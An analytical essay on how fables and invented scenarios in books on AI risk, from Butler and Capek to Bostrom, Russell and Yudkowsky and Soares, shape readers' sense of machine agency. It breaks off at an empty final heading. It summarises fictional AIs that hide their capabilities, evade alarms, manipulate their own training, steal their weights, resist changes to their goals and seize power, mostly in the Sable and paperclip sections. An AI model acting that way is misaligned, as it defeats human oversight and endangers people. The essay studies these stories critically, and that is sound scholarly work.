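# Fiction and fable in writing on AI risk, and how they shape readers' sense of machine agency

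## Stories, personification and machine agency: terms and background

Books and essays that warn general readers about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on stories. Some are fables, such as the tale of sparrows and an owl that opens Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Others are invented futures with a machine as the main character, such as the account of an AI named Sable in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Writers now also retell real incidents from 2026 in much the same way. Any of these stories might make readers more worried about AI, lead them to see the machine as an agent with its own purposes, or do both.

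Writers who warn about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, have to invent both the event and the actor, whereas writers who warn about earthquakes can describe one that has happened. They then need verbs for what the invented actor does, and most English verbs for pursuing, avoiding and acquiring things developed to describe people and animals.

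This section uses an invented example, much smaller than the events in the books. A weather company runs a program whose task is to lower the error in its forecasts. Over one weekend, the program rents four hundred extra processors through the company's cloud account. On Monday, the staff find better forecasts and a very large bill.

### Terms

A *narrative device* is any use of story in an argument. A *fable* or *parable* is a short invented tale that teaches a lesson through characters who stand for something else. A fable for the weather company might be about a king who orders his cook to improve the soup and comes home to find that the cook has sold the castle to buy saffron. The reader has to apply the lesson about the cook to the program, and the fable contains no evidence that the two are alike.

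A *scenario* is an invented but literal sequence of future events, told to show how an outcome could come about. The processors, the account and the weekend would all appear in it as themselves. Some researchers write scenarios as a working method. The research group AI Impacts keeps a collection, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, that includes draft vignettes whose authors ask readers to point out departures from realism. Readers can fault a scenario for getting cloud accounts wrong, but that kind of criticism would be beside the point for the story about the cook.

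A *vivid example* is a concrete, easily pictured case, real or invented, that stands for a general claim. The bill on Monday morning could be one. Even if the bill were real, it would show only that such a thing can happen, and a writer would need many cases to show that it usually happens.

*Personification* is a writer's choice to present a machine as if it were a person. *Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human capacities or traits to something that is not human, in language or in belief. A writer may personify a program for convenience without believing it has human traits, and a reader may credit a program with feelings after reading a dry technical manual. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between the human-like cues that designers build into a system and how observers interpret it. Counting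 the personifications in a book therefore does not measure what its readers believe.

A single verb can be enough to personify something. Freire and colleagues point out that in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb puts the program in the grammatical place of a speaker. They add that the grammar may not cause anthropomorphism but could strengthen it.

The remaining terms concern the machine itself. *Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that reliably steers towards an outcome as circumstances change, whatever goes on inside the system. An observer can test for it. Suppose the company closes its account with the first cloud supplier. If the program then rents from a second supplier, or frees processors by shutting down other jobs, that is evidence of goal-directed behaviour. If the program repeats the same failed request all weekend, it is following a fixed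 routine and the term does not apply.

Attributing *intent* to a system is a stronger claim, because it means that the system itself holds a purpose and acts on it. A list of rented processors is relevant but inconclusive evidence of intent, since the same list could come from a program that holds a purpose or from one that runs through a well-trained sequence of steps. Freire and colleagues offer the term "agentic tool", which does not include human-like intention, for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and constraints.

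*Consciousness*, by contrast, concerns whether the system has any experience at all. Freire and colleagues report that psychologists sort the minds people perceive along two dimensions: agency, which covers planning and self-control, and experience, which covers pain, pleasure and hunger. People can credit something with agency without crediting it with experience. A program might in principle have a goal without feeling anything, just as a newborn baby feels pain without being able to plan.

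### One event in four descriptions

A writer could report the weather company's weekend in any of these ways.

| Description | Possible wording | Who acts | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character's wish | "The program was hungry for power. While its makers slept, it helped itself to four hundred processors." | The program | The program, with its makers as victims |
| Goal-directed behaviour | "When the error stops falling, the program gets more processors. If one supplier refuses, it goes to another." | The program, with no claim about its inner life | Unsettled: somebody set the goal and left the routes open |
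| Mechanism | "Training strengthened the outputs that came before a lower error. Requests for processors came before a lower error, so they became frequent." | No one; there are only processes | No one in view |
| The company's act | "The company gave the program an account with no spending limit and went home for the weekend." | The company | The company |

Only the wish description requires intent. It also changes the meaning of "power" in a way that is easy to miss. The program acquired computing power, but "hungry for power" refers to the kind of power tyrants want, and nothing that happened over the weekend supports that change.

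A description of the program's goals and a description of its mechanism can both be true, just as a chess player can be attacking a bishop while neurons fire. An engineer needs the mechanism to retrain the program, but the goal is more useful to a manager who wants to predict what will happen after the first supplier closes the account. Someone who had read only the sentence about training might not expect the program to turn to a second supplier. Technical wording can therefore mislead too, by making a flexible system look inert.

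Describing the event as the company's act puts responsibility where a court would probably start, but it is a simplification. "The company" stands for an engineer who opened the account and perhaps a manager who wanted results by Monday, and neither of them chose to rent four hundred processors. If the program had broken into a stranger's computers instead, the sentence about the spending limit would still be true, but it would leave out the break-in, the most important fact of the weekend.

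A warning about advanced AI can describe a system as goal-directed without claiming that it wants anything. A system that reliably acquires resources in pursuit of its task, in ways its operators did not foresee and cannot stop, is dangerous whether or not it has desires. Saying that the system wants things adds a claim the warning doesn't depend on, though there is a fair reason to say it, since the wording is shorter and easier to follow.

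### The chain that critics assume

Critics of these books often assume a four-part causal chain. The *text* presents the machine as a person. This strengthens the reader's *sense of machine agency*, the degree to which the reader thinks the machine acts on goals or intentions of its own. That raises the reader's *belief about risk*, which then shifts a *policy preference*, for instance towards a ban on certain research.

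Each link needs its own evidence. To test the first, a researcher could give some readers the "hungry for power" wording and others the sentence about training, then ask both groups whether the program meant to do what it did. This would not show whether the wording affected readers' fear. Many fictional robots have wishes and are lovable, so a stronger sense of agency might not change worry, or might even lower it. Worry can also rise without any sense of agency, as it does about asbestos. The last link needs separate evidence because two readers who are equally alarmed by what happened over the weekend might favour different policies. One might want a licence for cloud accounts, and the other a larger budget for the weather company's rivals. A reader who blames the program may even see less reason to regulate the company.

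An experiment that records only which text people read and how strict they want the rules to be also cannot show why the text had an effect. If readers of the personified text favour stricter rules, the text may have led them to attribute more agency to machines, or it may simply have been more gripping.

In a passage that introduces his essay in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Reading the stories can show whether authors write machines this way, but not whether readers then attribute the same psychology to real machines.

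### Forerunners: Butler, Capek and Wiener

The devices are much older than the recent books. People often cite three earlier writers as prophets of machine takeover, but what each of them wrote is odder than that reputation suggests.

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) grew from a newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines", which he published under the name Cellarius in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, as he recalls in the novel's preface. The narrator visits a country that has destroyed most of its machinery, and translates the treatise that persuaded the people to do so. Its author argues that machines' having little consciousness now is "no security" against their becoming conscious later. A mollusc has little consciousness too, he writes, and machines have changed more in a few hundred years than animals and plants have in ages. Attributing possible consciousness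 to machines goes further than attributing goals or intent. Other parts of the treatise don't depend on machine consciousness, as when the author points to the men who already spend their lives tending engines.

Butler also wrote a second article, which he described as treating machines "from a different point of view". He reused it in *Erewhon*, where a rival writer regards machines as extra limbs of the human body. On that view, the four hundred processors would be an extra limb of the weather company. The novel therefore has one invented author who presents machines as agents and another who presents them as tools. It also treats as a joke the whole chain from text to policy that the critics describe, with one book convincing a nation to smash its machines.

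The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Capek that premiered in Prague in 1921. The word derives from *robota*, which means forced labour. The play's Robots are biological rather than metal, and workers mix them in troughs and spin their nerves in a mill. According to the MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, Capek told a London paper that the Robots' inventor wanted to make a man in the chemical and biological sense.

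Early in the English version of Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the characters disagree about why a Robot now and then throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and blame "some breakdown in the mechanism". Helena Glory, a visitor who wants to free the Robots, answers, "No, no, that's the soul." Ten years later a Robot called Radius has an attack. Dr. Gall, the factory's physiologist, pricks his hand with a needle, threatens him with the stamping mill, listens to his heart and concludes that he is hardly a Robot any longer. Radius says he wants to be master over people.

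Helena is more or less right within the play because Capek made her so. A playwright can decide that a machine has intent and write a speech for it that proves this. People investigating the weather company's program can't settle the question that way, so a reader who is as certain about a real case as about the play is more certain than the evidence allows.

Blame is less clear in the play. As the Robots gather outside the house, one manager insists that only they are to blame. Alquist, the builder, blames everyone in the room for pursuing profit and progress, as well as the shareholders and their dividends. Gall blames himself because he secretly altered the Robots' "irritability", and Helena says he did it at her request. Governments had turned the Robots into soldiers years before, and Gall calls it a crime that Europe taught them to fight. Different people therefore gave the Robots the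 will to revolt and the means to do it. Capek later protested at how much attention critics gave to the machines, writing "I was much more interested in men than in Robots" in a reply quoted on Seton Hill University's page *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

The third forerunner was Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took up the old tales in a short article for *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he credits Butler with the prediction that machines might take control of mankind, though Butler had made it only under a pen name and through an invented author. Wiener's own argument starts from checkers programs that, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed them.

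Wiener first uses the sorcerer's apprentice to make a point about time. The boy sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know the words that would stop it. Similarly, the operators of a machine that works faster than they can follow may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. Wiener adds a literal case, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Neither the broom nor the factory wants anything, and the harm comes from stopping too late, as it does in the weather company's weekend.

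Wiener's second point is about the instruction itself. In "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. Wiener reads the magic as literal, explaining in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) that the paw grants what people ask for, not what they intend. The couple had not specified that they did not want the money if it meant losing their son. In 1960 he drew the lesson for engineers that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

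Not all the tales fit that lesson. Wiener lists the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights* among his stories of literal-minded magic, but the genie acts from malice, having resolved to kill whoever frees him. The monkey's paw is a doubtful example too. In Wiener's own summary, a holy man enchanted it to prove the folly of defying fate, so the harm to the couple is what he intended and not an accident of wording. Only the broom is clearly an instrument that does as it was told. Wiener's argument doesn't depend on these tales, because he also makes it with the bottle factory, which involves no magic. But a reader who remembers the genie better than the bottles will picture an enemy where Wiener meant to describe a badly specified order. Wiener himself shifts between the two ideas in the same article, when he compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate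 their Roman masters.

He also saw that such talk can help the people in charge avoid blame. In *God & Golem, Inc.* he describes a wish to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on chance, on superiors, or on a mechanical device that one cannot fully understand but that is taken to be objective. A weather company that had to explain a large bill would have that motive for describing its program as a character with wishes.

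## Fables and analogies in books on advanced AI

Popular books on advanced AI often introduce an argument with a short tale. In most of these tales, a weak party brings a strong one into the world and has cause to regret it. The tales differ greatly in how much of a mind the strong party has, and in one of the best known it never appears.

### The sparrows and the missing owl

*The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, which opens Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, begins with a flock resting after days of nest-building and talking about how easy life would be with an owl. It could help with the nests, look after the old and the young, give advice and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, the elder-bird, proposes sending scouts to find an abandoned owlet or an egg, and adds that a crow chick or a baby weasel might also do. Only Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow "with a fretful temperament", asks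 whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. Pastus replies that taming sounds exceedingly difficult and finding an egg will be difficult enough, so they should start with the egg. Most of the flock flies off, while two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. The tale ends without an owl appearing or anyone being hurt.

The owl stands for the machine. It acts only in the sparrows' daydreams, where it is a helpful servant. The sparrows, who stand for people, do all the wanting and arguing, so although the fable personifies birds, it hardly personifies machines.

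The fable deals very well with the question of what to do first. The sparrows who stay behind find that Pastus was right that taming an owl is hard, "especially in the absence of an actual owl to practice on". Careful as they are, they can't test their methods until the danger has arrived. Bostrom makes the link to AI explicit in the last line, where the sparrows fear that the flock will return before they have solved "the control problem", his term for keeping a superintelligence to its makers' purposes.

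Bostrom never writes that owls eat small birds, but readers know it and so see the danger. The substitutes Pastus suggests, crows and weasels, are also predators that raid nests. By choosing predators, Bostrom assumes in the fable that a superintelligence would be dangerous by default, which he has to argue for in the rest of the book. If the flock had gone looking for a calf, Scronkfinkle would seem a crank. One reader, whose blog links to the extract, set the owl beside "a man-eating shark inside our computers". That is only one reader, but Bostrom does little to discourage the pairing.

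An egg is also an odd analogy for an engineering project. An owlet hatches with an owl's appetites whatever the sparrows intend, but Bostrom (2003) had written in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the designers of a superintelligence would specify its original motivations. The egg better suits the later view in Yudkowsky and Soares's (2025) *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "Grown, not crafted". Even on that view the comparison is loose, because developers choose what they train a system on, while the sparrows had no part in making owls.

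Retelling a fable can change its moral. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2014) wrote that Bostrom's sparrow fable ends with a group of sparrows setting out to look for an egg, and that it has "no real ending". He left out the sparrows who stay behind. Bostrom arguably cared most about these sparrows, since he told the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that one of his aims was to break the control problem into pieces that researchers could work on.

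### Gorillas, aliens and dragons

Gleiser mentions a second comparison from the start of *Superintelligence*. Gorillas depend on human goodwill to survive, and humans might come to depend on the goodwill of machines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later named this comparison "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). The AI safety researcher Scott Emmons quotes the passage as a good example of an expert sounding like a human being.

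Russell begins with the "queasy feeling" people get at the thought of something more intelligent than themselves. He then says that around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. If gorillas could give an opinion of the result, he argues, it would be very negative, because their species has no future beyond what humans allow. He asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

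In Russell's comparison with gorillas, humans stand in for the machine. Readers know from their own experience that humans have plans and appetites, so they attribute a complete human mind to the machine without Russell having to describe one. The comparison explains dependence well. Most people bear gorillas no ill will, and some work hard to save them, but the gorillas' fate still depends on human decisions. A machine could have the same power over humanity without wanting to hurt anyone.

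Russell's comparison also brings in the idea of a rival species. Humans crowd out gorillas because evolved creatures need food and land, but a program needs such things only if its goal requires them. People also decide what AI to build, whereas the gorillas' ancestors did not decide to produce humans. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) retells the story with a species whose ancestors "inadvertently spawned" its intellectual superiors, and states without the necessary argument that the connection to AI "should be obvious". Bostrom draws a more modest conclusion, which seems about as much as an analogy of this kind can support. He told Fitch that the rise of *Homo sapiens*, which went badly for the Neanderthals, gives "some prima facie reason for concern", enough to justify looking in detail at what could go wrong. He said a stronger case needs specifics that take a full book.

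In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and receiving an out-of-office reply. The aliens have minds, but the joke is about human complacency. He makes nearly the same point a few pages later, when he compares AI researchers who deny that their field can succeed to a bus driver who is heading for a cliff with all of humanity on board and promises that the bus will run out of fuel first. The warning against complacency works just as well with a cliff, which has no intentions, so it doesn't depend on giving the machine a mind.

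Yudkowsky and Soares take the idea of a rival much further in an appendix to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they compare AIs to dragons. They are answering the objection that AI might improve slowly. If people tried to enslave dragons, they reply, it would hardly matter how fast the dragons grew up, because the adults would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a critique by three writers at the AI company Mechanize, quotes the analogy.

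That nod implies that the dragons have a common purpose, that each knows the others share it, and that they can agree without a word on when to act. The argument needs only the much weaker premise that a system which is safe while weak may be unsafe once it is strong. A dam that holds at low water and fails in a flood would illustrate that premise, but it would not show a system resisting correction, which Yudkowsky and Soares also have in mind.

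### King Midas and the faulty wish

Russell's other well-known device, the story of King Midas, doesn't need a rival to humans. In the version in AI and Faith's review of his book, Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold and gets exactly that. His food, drink and family turn to gold, and he dies in misery and starvation. The golden touch, which stands for the machine, has no mind, and the fault is in what Midas wished for.

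The Midas story has the same lesson that Wiener drew from the monkey's paw, but it is a better choice because nobody in it intends the harm. In Ovid's version, the god grants the wish as a reward and is sorry that Midas chose so badly.

Before the book appeared, the Future of Life Institute quoted Russell as saying that the risk lies in the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. The Midas story illustrates the unpredictability, but only some versions illustrate the irreversibility. In Ovid's, the god relents and lets Midas wash the gift off in a river.

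Russell objects to how AI developers define intelligence. In the "standard model" of AI, as 80,000 Hours summarise it, developers measure intelligence as the ability to achieve a definite, completely known objective that they have stated explicitly. A machine that improves by this measure also gets better at achieving an objective its makers stated wrongly. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that the pursuit of ever more intelligence is a mistake, and "not because of some vague fear of being superseded". That fits a little awkwardly with the gorilla problem, which opens with a queasy feeling much like that fear. He proposes a machine that remains uncertain about what people want, and so defers to them and lets them switch it off. The Midas myth has no counterpart to this, since the golden touch has no way of checking what the king wanted.

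Russell's literal example is the software that selects content on social media. He argues that its designers ask for clicks and get software that changes users to obtain them. The fault is again in the objective, so his argument needs no hostile machine. But he slips into describing one that schemes a little when he writes that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind "like any rational entity", for the sake of "its own reward". He then lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, a far larger causal claim than the example can support by itself. A few words later he returns to describing the algorithm as "a few lines of code".

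The myth also assumes that the machine will take on the objective exactly as stated. Midas at least got what he asked for.

### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's most famous example, the paperclip maximiser, is partly meant to counter anthropomorphism. In a 2003 paper, he calls anthropomorphising superintelligence "a most fecund source of misconceptions" and argues that artificial intellects need not have human-like motives. He supports this with two examples. One is a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to free itself. The other is the paperclip maximiser, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal".

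Bostrom describes the machine directly rather than through a stand-in, so this is closer to a very short scenario than to a fable. He gives the machine intent in the full sense: it has a purpose, plans for it and defends it. He gives it no greed or hatred, and he leaves open whether such a machine would have any inner life. In the psychologists' terms, it has agency but may lack experience. His pronouns are similarly mixed, with "who" for a person and "its" for a thing in a single clause.

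The paper explains why such a machine would resist a change to so silly a goal, though Bostrom applies the reasoning there to a friendly machine, where the result is welcome. An agent judges each option by the goals it holds at the time. If its top goal is X, turning itself into an agent that wants Y would make X less likely, so it declines. The same reasoning that keeps a machine friendly when its top goal is the welfare of humanity would keep it making paperclips if that were its top goal.

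Bostrom limits the argument to machines with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", a condition that popular versions tend to omit. He notes that humans have competing drives and may not have a top goal. A system with similarly competing drives might not defend any one of them as firmly. The tale also assumes that the machine is powerful enough to resist successfully, which Bostrom argues for separately.

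The cause of the disaster has also changed over time. In the 2003 version, a well-meaning team of programmers made "a big mistake in designing" the machine's goal system. In some later retellings, a paperclip company builds the machine to make paperclips and gets far too many, as in the Midas story. Bostrom invited that reading by closing the passage with a warning to be careful about what we wish for. But a machine that follows an order too literally has a different fault from one that ends up with a goal nobody chose. Engineers could address the first fault with better instructions, but even perfect instructions would not prevent the second.

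### Parables about training

Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned that AIs will have goals nobody chose. On the website for their book, they argue that sufficiently smart AIs "will develop goals of their own" that conflict with human ones. They explain much of this through parables, and an entire part of the book tells the story of Sable. The *Book Review* in the newsletter Changing Lanes reports that every chapter starts with a parable, and the review starts with one of its own in reply.

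Barnett and colleagues describe two fictions in the chapter where Yudkowsky and Soares make their main argument about goals. One is a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two alien creatures observing Earth from above. The other is a series of vignettes about an invented company, Galvanic, that trains an AI called Mink. Both lead up to the claim that there will be no "simple, predictable relationship" between what programmers think they are commanding and what they get. Yudkowsky and Soares see three places where a mismatch can arise: what the training actually teaches, the motivations that develop inside the AI, and how the AI satisfies those motivations once it has more power.

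The aliens stand for the developers, natural selection for the training process, and humanity for the trained system. In the book's example, an alien who knew that evolution had favoured a taste for energy-rich food might predict that people would crave bear fat with honey and flakes of salt, but people turned out to like ice cream.

In the ice cream analogy, as in the gorilla problem, humans stand in for the machine, so the stand-in has a full human mind, but here it harms no one. Readers know what it is like to want ice cream without thinking about survival or descendants, so they can see how a training process might produce a desire that the goal of the training doesn't explain. The analogy conveys this much faster than a definition would.

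The parable assumes that natural selection resembles gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. Barnett and colleagues object that selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. They prefer a comparison with upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. The parable would have prepared readers for the opposite conclusion if its two aliens had been watching a school instead of a planet.

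*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the book's online supplement, presents a mind with nothing human in it. It responds to people who hope that a superintelligence would naturally come to share human emotions. It notes that the chess program Stockfish is "neither happy nor sad" and still beats the best players. It then describes a hypothetical AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes, and asks whether anyone could talk it into adopting happiness.

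The AI simulates its future self and correctly predicts that it would be happy and would never want to go back. It also predicts that a happy AI would spend some resources on staying happy, which would mean fewer cubes, so it declines. To make the refusal seem reasonable, Yudkowsky and Soares reverse the case. If an alien offered you a pill that would make you obsessed with titanium cubes, they argue, you should refuse it even though your future self would beg to keep the obsession.

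This repeats Bostrom's argument about goals but shows the steps. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they aren't predicting that the first superintelligence would work this way, only showing that the human way isn't the only one. Their publisher makes a similar distinction in its description of the book, saying that whether the AI "thinks" or "feels" is irrelevant but that it will have objectives. The cube-maker has intent but no feelings, while the dragons exchange a knowing look, even though both come from supplements to the same book.

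### The devices compared

| Device | What stands for the machine | Source of the danger | Intent implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows | An owl that never appears | Fetching the owl before learning to tame it | An animal's appetite, which the reader supplies |
| Gorilla problem | Humanity | Greater intelligence in another species | Human purposes, not necessarily hostile |
| Dragons | Captive dragons | Strength that outgrows control | Shared and hostile |
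| King Midas | The golden touch | The wish | None |
| Paperclip maximiser | The machine itself | A mistake in its goal system | One goal, which it plans for and defends, without malice |
| Aliens watching Earth | Humanity, as the product of evolution | Desires that the training process doesn't predict | Human desires, with no plan against anyone |
| Titanium cubes | The machine itself | A goal with no place for people | One goal, without feelings |

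The complaint that AI fables turn machines into people therefore applies to the dragons but not to Midas. The amount of intent in these fables also has little to do with how badly they end. Midas starves although his story contains no hostile mind, while the aliens' human subjects have full minds and merely end up with ice cream. A researcher could use these differences to study whether machine intent makes a warning more frightening, though the tales also vary in length, humour and familiarity.

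### The case for writing more fables

One fiction writer who worries about AI has called for more fables about it, each with one lesson and short enough for a winter evening by the fire. Stories of djinn and golems already cover systems that do exactly what people tell them to do, with results those people regret. But the writer knew of no equally good fable about a system that comes out of training with a goal its developers didn't intend. The writer dislikes propaganda and wants fables to convey small ideas that help readers reach their own conclusions.

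The proposal treats fiction as a possible remedy for anthropomorphism, although the usual worry is that stories encourage it. People spend their lives working out what other people think, so they will probably treat an AI as another person whatever medium they meet it in. Readers can easily accept a factual statement that an AI may have an alien psychology and then ignore it. A story can show characters making ordinary human guesses about such a mind and getting them wrong.

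In the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares only about eating tasty cheesecake. It uses up a whole galaxy over a million years trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. When further improvements become negligible, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that one forever. It knows that a human would find this boring, and it doesn't care. Readers who expect it to get bored can notice that they assumed it would react as a human would.

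Other attempts show how easily the remedy fails. In one serialised novel, a character uses three genies to demonstrate the danger of careless wishes. When his companion asks the second genie for a sausage, it kills an image of her with one and bows sarcastically. The lesson is supposed to be about wording, but this genie is plainly spiteful, and better wording would only partly protect against spite. The third genie makes the point properly because it tries its best to help, yet a wish for meaningful lives full of fun ends with humanity wiping out alien species and turning their worlds into orchestras.

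Writers on AI risk also disagree about whether wish stories still teach the right lesson. Some now avoid them because the stories imply that someone will be able to choose a superintelligence's goal, and these writers doubt that current training methods allow this. Others reply that it may become possible, and that people would then need to know how to choose well.

Narrators with strange goals are also difficult to write. In a story written for a philosophy collection, the narrator belongs to a population of humans aligned to ants. He spears an anteater, which he regards as evil incarnate, and returns to his colony satisfied. When the ants later begin to die in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. The narrator's goal is very strange, but his loathing and satisfaction are familiar human feelings, and he would be much harder to follow without them.

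## Scenarios in which the AI is a character

A writer who wants to show step by step how an AI might take over has to make the AI a character, usually with a name, a plan and a narrator who explains its reasons. Bostrom didn't need to do this in his sparrow fable, where the owl never appears.

The biggest difference is that a narrator can tell readers what a program was able to do and why it held back, while people investigating a real program have no such source. Suppose someone turned the weather company's weekend into a chapter and called the program Nimbus: "By Saturday night Nimbus could have halved the error. It cut the error by only a tenth, because a perfect forecast would have led the accountants to investigate." The company's logs would show the same drop of a tenth if the program could do no better. Three well-known scenarios use this kind of narration to very different degrees.

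### The Omega Team and Prometheus

Max Tegmark (2017) opens his book *Life 3.0* with "The Tale of the Omega Team", which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas are a secretive group inside a technology company. One Friday morning they launch Prometheus, an AI they have made very good at programming other AI systems, and let it redesign itself. By nightfall they are ready to make money with it on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where they double their money every eight hours until they are making about $1 million a day. They move on to animated films, then to technology companies, news channels and elections, and by the end they run the planet.

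People make nearly all the decisions in the tale. The Omegas choose the hour of the launch. They tell Prometheus to start with animation so that nobody asks who the actors are, and they buy the advertising themselves because they don't trust Prometheus to do it. They also do most of the lying. They open thousands of Mechanical Turk accounts in invented names, set up fake film suppliers in places few journalists would visit, and hire spokespeople to repeat the cover story.

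The best example is the Omegas' choice of business, which they discuss without Prometheus. They first want to sell computer games, which they think could bring in $250 million in a week, but a cybersecurity specialist on the team talks them out of it. She argues that games need full access to the player's computer, so the Omegas couldn't confine the code and Prometheus might break out, so they make films instead.

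Tegmark describes the confinement in detail. Prometheus has no internet connection, and the programs it writes for Mechanical Turk run inside a simulated computer nicknamed Pandora's Box. A program that transcribes speech receives a single audio file and outputs a single text document. The system then wipes the memory and reinstalls the program so it can't learn from one job to the next.

The narrator describes no comparable inner life for Prometheus, which mostly designs, writes, predicts and advises. In a comparison with a human child, the narrator says it "could learn whatever it wanted", but readers never find out what it wants. The Omegas worry that its goals might change as it improves, and the narrator doesn't say whether they do. Even when Prometheus writes perceptive film reviews, the Omegas, not Prometheus, conclude that it will know what success means for its own films.

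The Omegas may have less control than their decisions suggest. In its first week Prometheus gives them a detailed growth plan, which it keeps revising, and it later advises them on whom to bribe. Near the end it has "carefully selected" people to run for office and "pulled all its strings" to get them elected, and Tegmark doesn't mention the Omegas there. He also doesn't say who arranged the "carefully orchestrated coups" that remove dictators. People who choose among options drawn up by a much cleverer adviser may have little real choice. But nothing in the tale shows that the plan serves the machine's own purposes, and the last question, "what specifically was their plan?", is about the Omegas. The tale gives readers at least as much reason to fear a few people with an obedient machine as to fear a disobedient one.

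In a brief note after the Nautilus extract, readers learn that the story is fictional and are asked whether "something remotely like" it could occur and whether they would want it to. The note gives no dates or probabilities.

### Sable and Galvanic

Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle chapters of their book to Sable, an AI trained by the invented company Galvanic. One night in the near future, Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 AI chips and sets it hard mathematical problems. Sable works on the problems, but it also uses some of its effort to gather knowledge and improve its own thinking. Its reasoning shifts into a form that Galvanic's alarms can't recognise. Sable then shapes its answers so that the next round of training will spread its plan to every later copy.

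Galvanic sells companies access to Sable, and Sable steals the file that contains it. Over the following months Sable scams people, befriends lonely ones and corrupts the training of rival AIs. It designs a virus that causes twelve kinds of cancer, and the survivors come to depend on Sable's cures and robots. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how to improve itself and becomes a superintelligence. The remaining humans die, perhaps as a side effect, when Sable's fusion reactors boil the oceans.

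In the Sable scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the narrator reports throughout what Sable, the AI, thinks. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours retold the story in its video series AI in Context, whose *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes several passages from the book. Sable "knows" that Galvanic will train it again tomorrow, and it may have a thought that it "wants" future copies to have more of. It solves a few of the mathematics problems but not the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. "It could solve it," the narrator says, but that would bring "more attention than it wants".

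The Sable story uses the same trick as Nimbus. Galvanic's staff see that a famous problem is still unsolved, as they would if Sable couldn't solve it. The narrator tells readers that Sable could, and that it is hiding both this ability and a plan. This is intent in the full sense, and readers have only the narrator's word for it.

The narrator also has to translate Sable's thoughts into English, which is unavoidable but makes a very strange mind sound familiar. Sable does most of its reasoning in lists of 16,384 numbers, and after an hour the content of its thoughts has changed too, much as the language of science differs from that of folk theory. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly want readers to find this alien. But the motive they report, avoiding attention, could belong to a clever employee with something to hide.

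Sable's intent is meant literally. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains that the story shows how an AI is liable to have "weird and unintended preferences". The story illustrates the book's argument about goals nobody chose but adds no evidence for it, because Sable would have preferences only if that argument were right.

People have a much smaller part than in Tegmark's tale. Galvanic trains Sable, tests it, trains it again and sells it, and each step advances a plan that nobody at the company knows about. The virus escapes from an institute in San Francisco, and the researcher responsible says he was trying to make a beneficial virus that his AI had suggested. In the logs, the AI repeatedly warns him against it. Anyone in the story who trusted the logs would blame him alone, but readers know Sable was behind it.

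*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* leaves more room for human choice. For example, governments could make DNA laboratories check for dangerous orders, or people could make a major effort to secure the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares add that extra time helps only if people use it to change course.

Most of the scenario's many caveats are in the supplement. *Resources for Part II* states that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that any one detailed path is unlikely. In a short coda in the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are predicting only the ending. They compare this to playing the chess program Stockfish, whose moves you can't foresee although "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call". The comparison works once a game is under way, because the player already knows that Stockfish plays to win. The book has to establish separately that an AI would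 be playing against people at all.

### AI 2027

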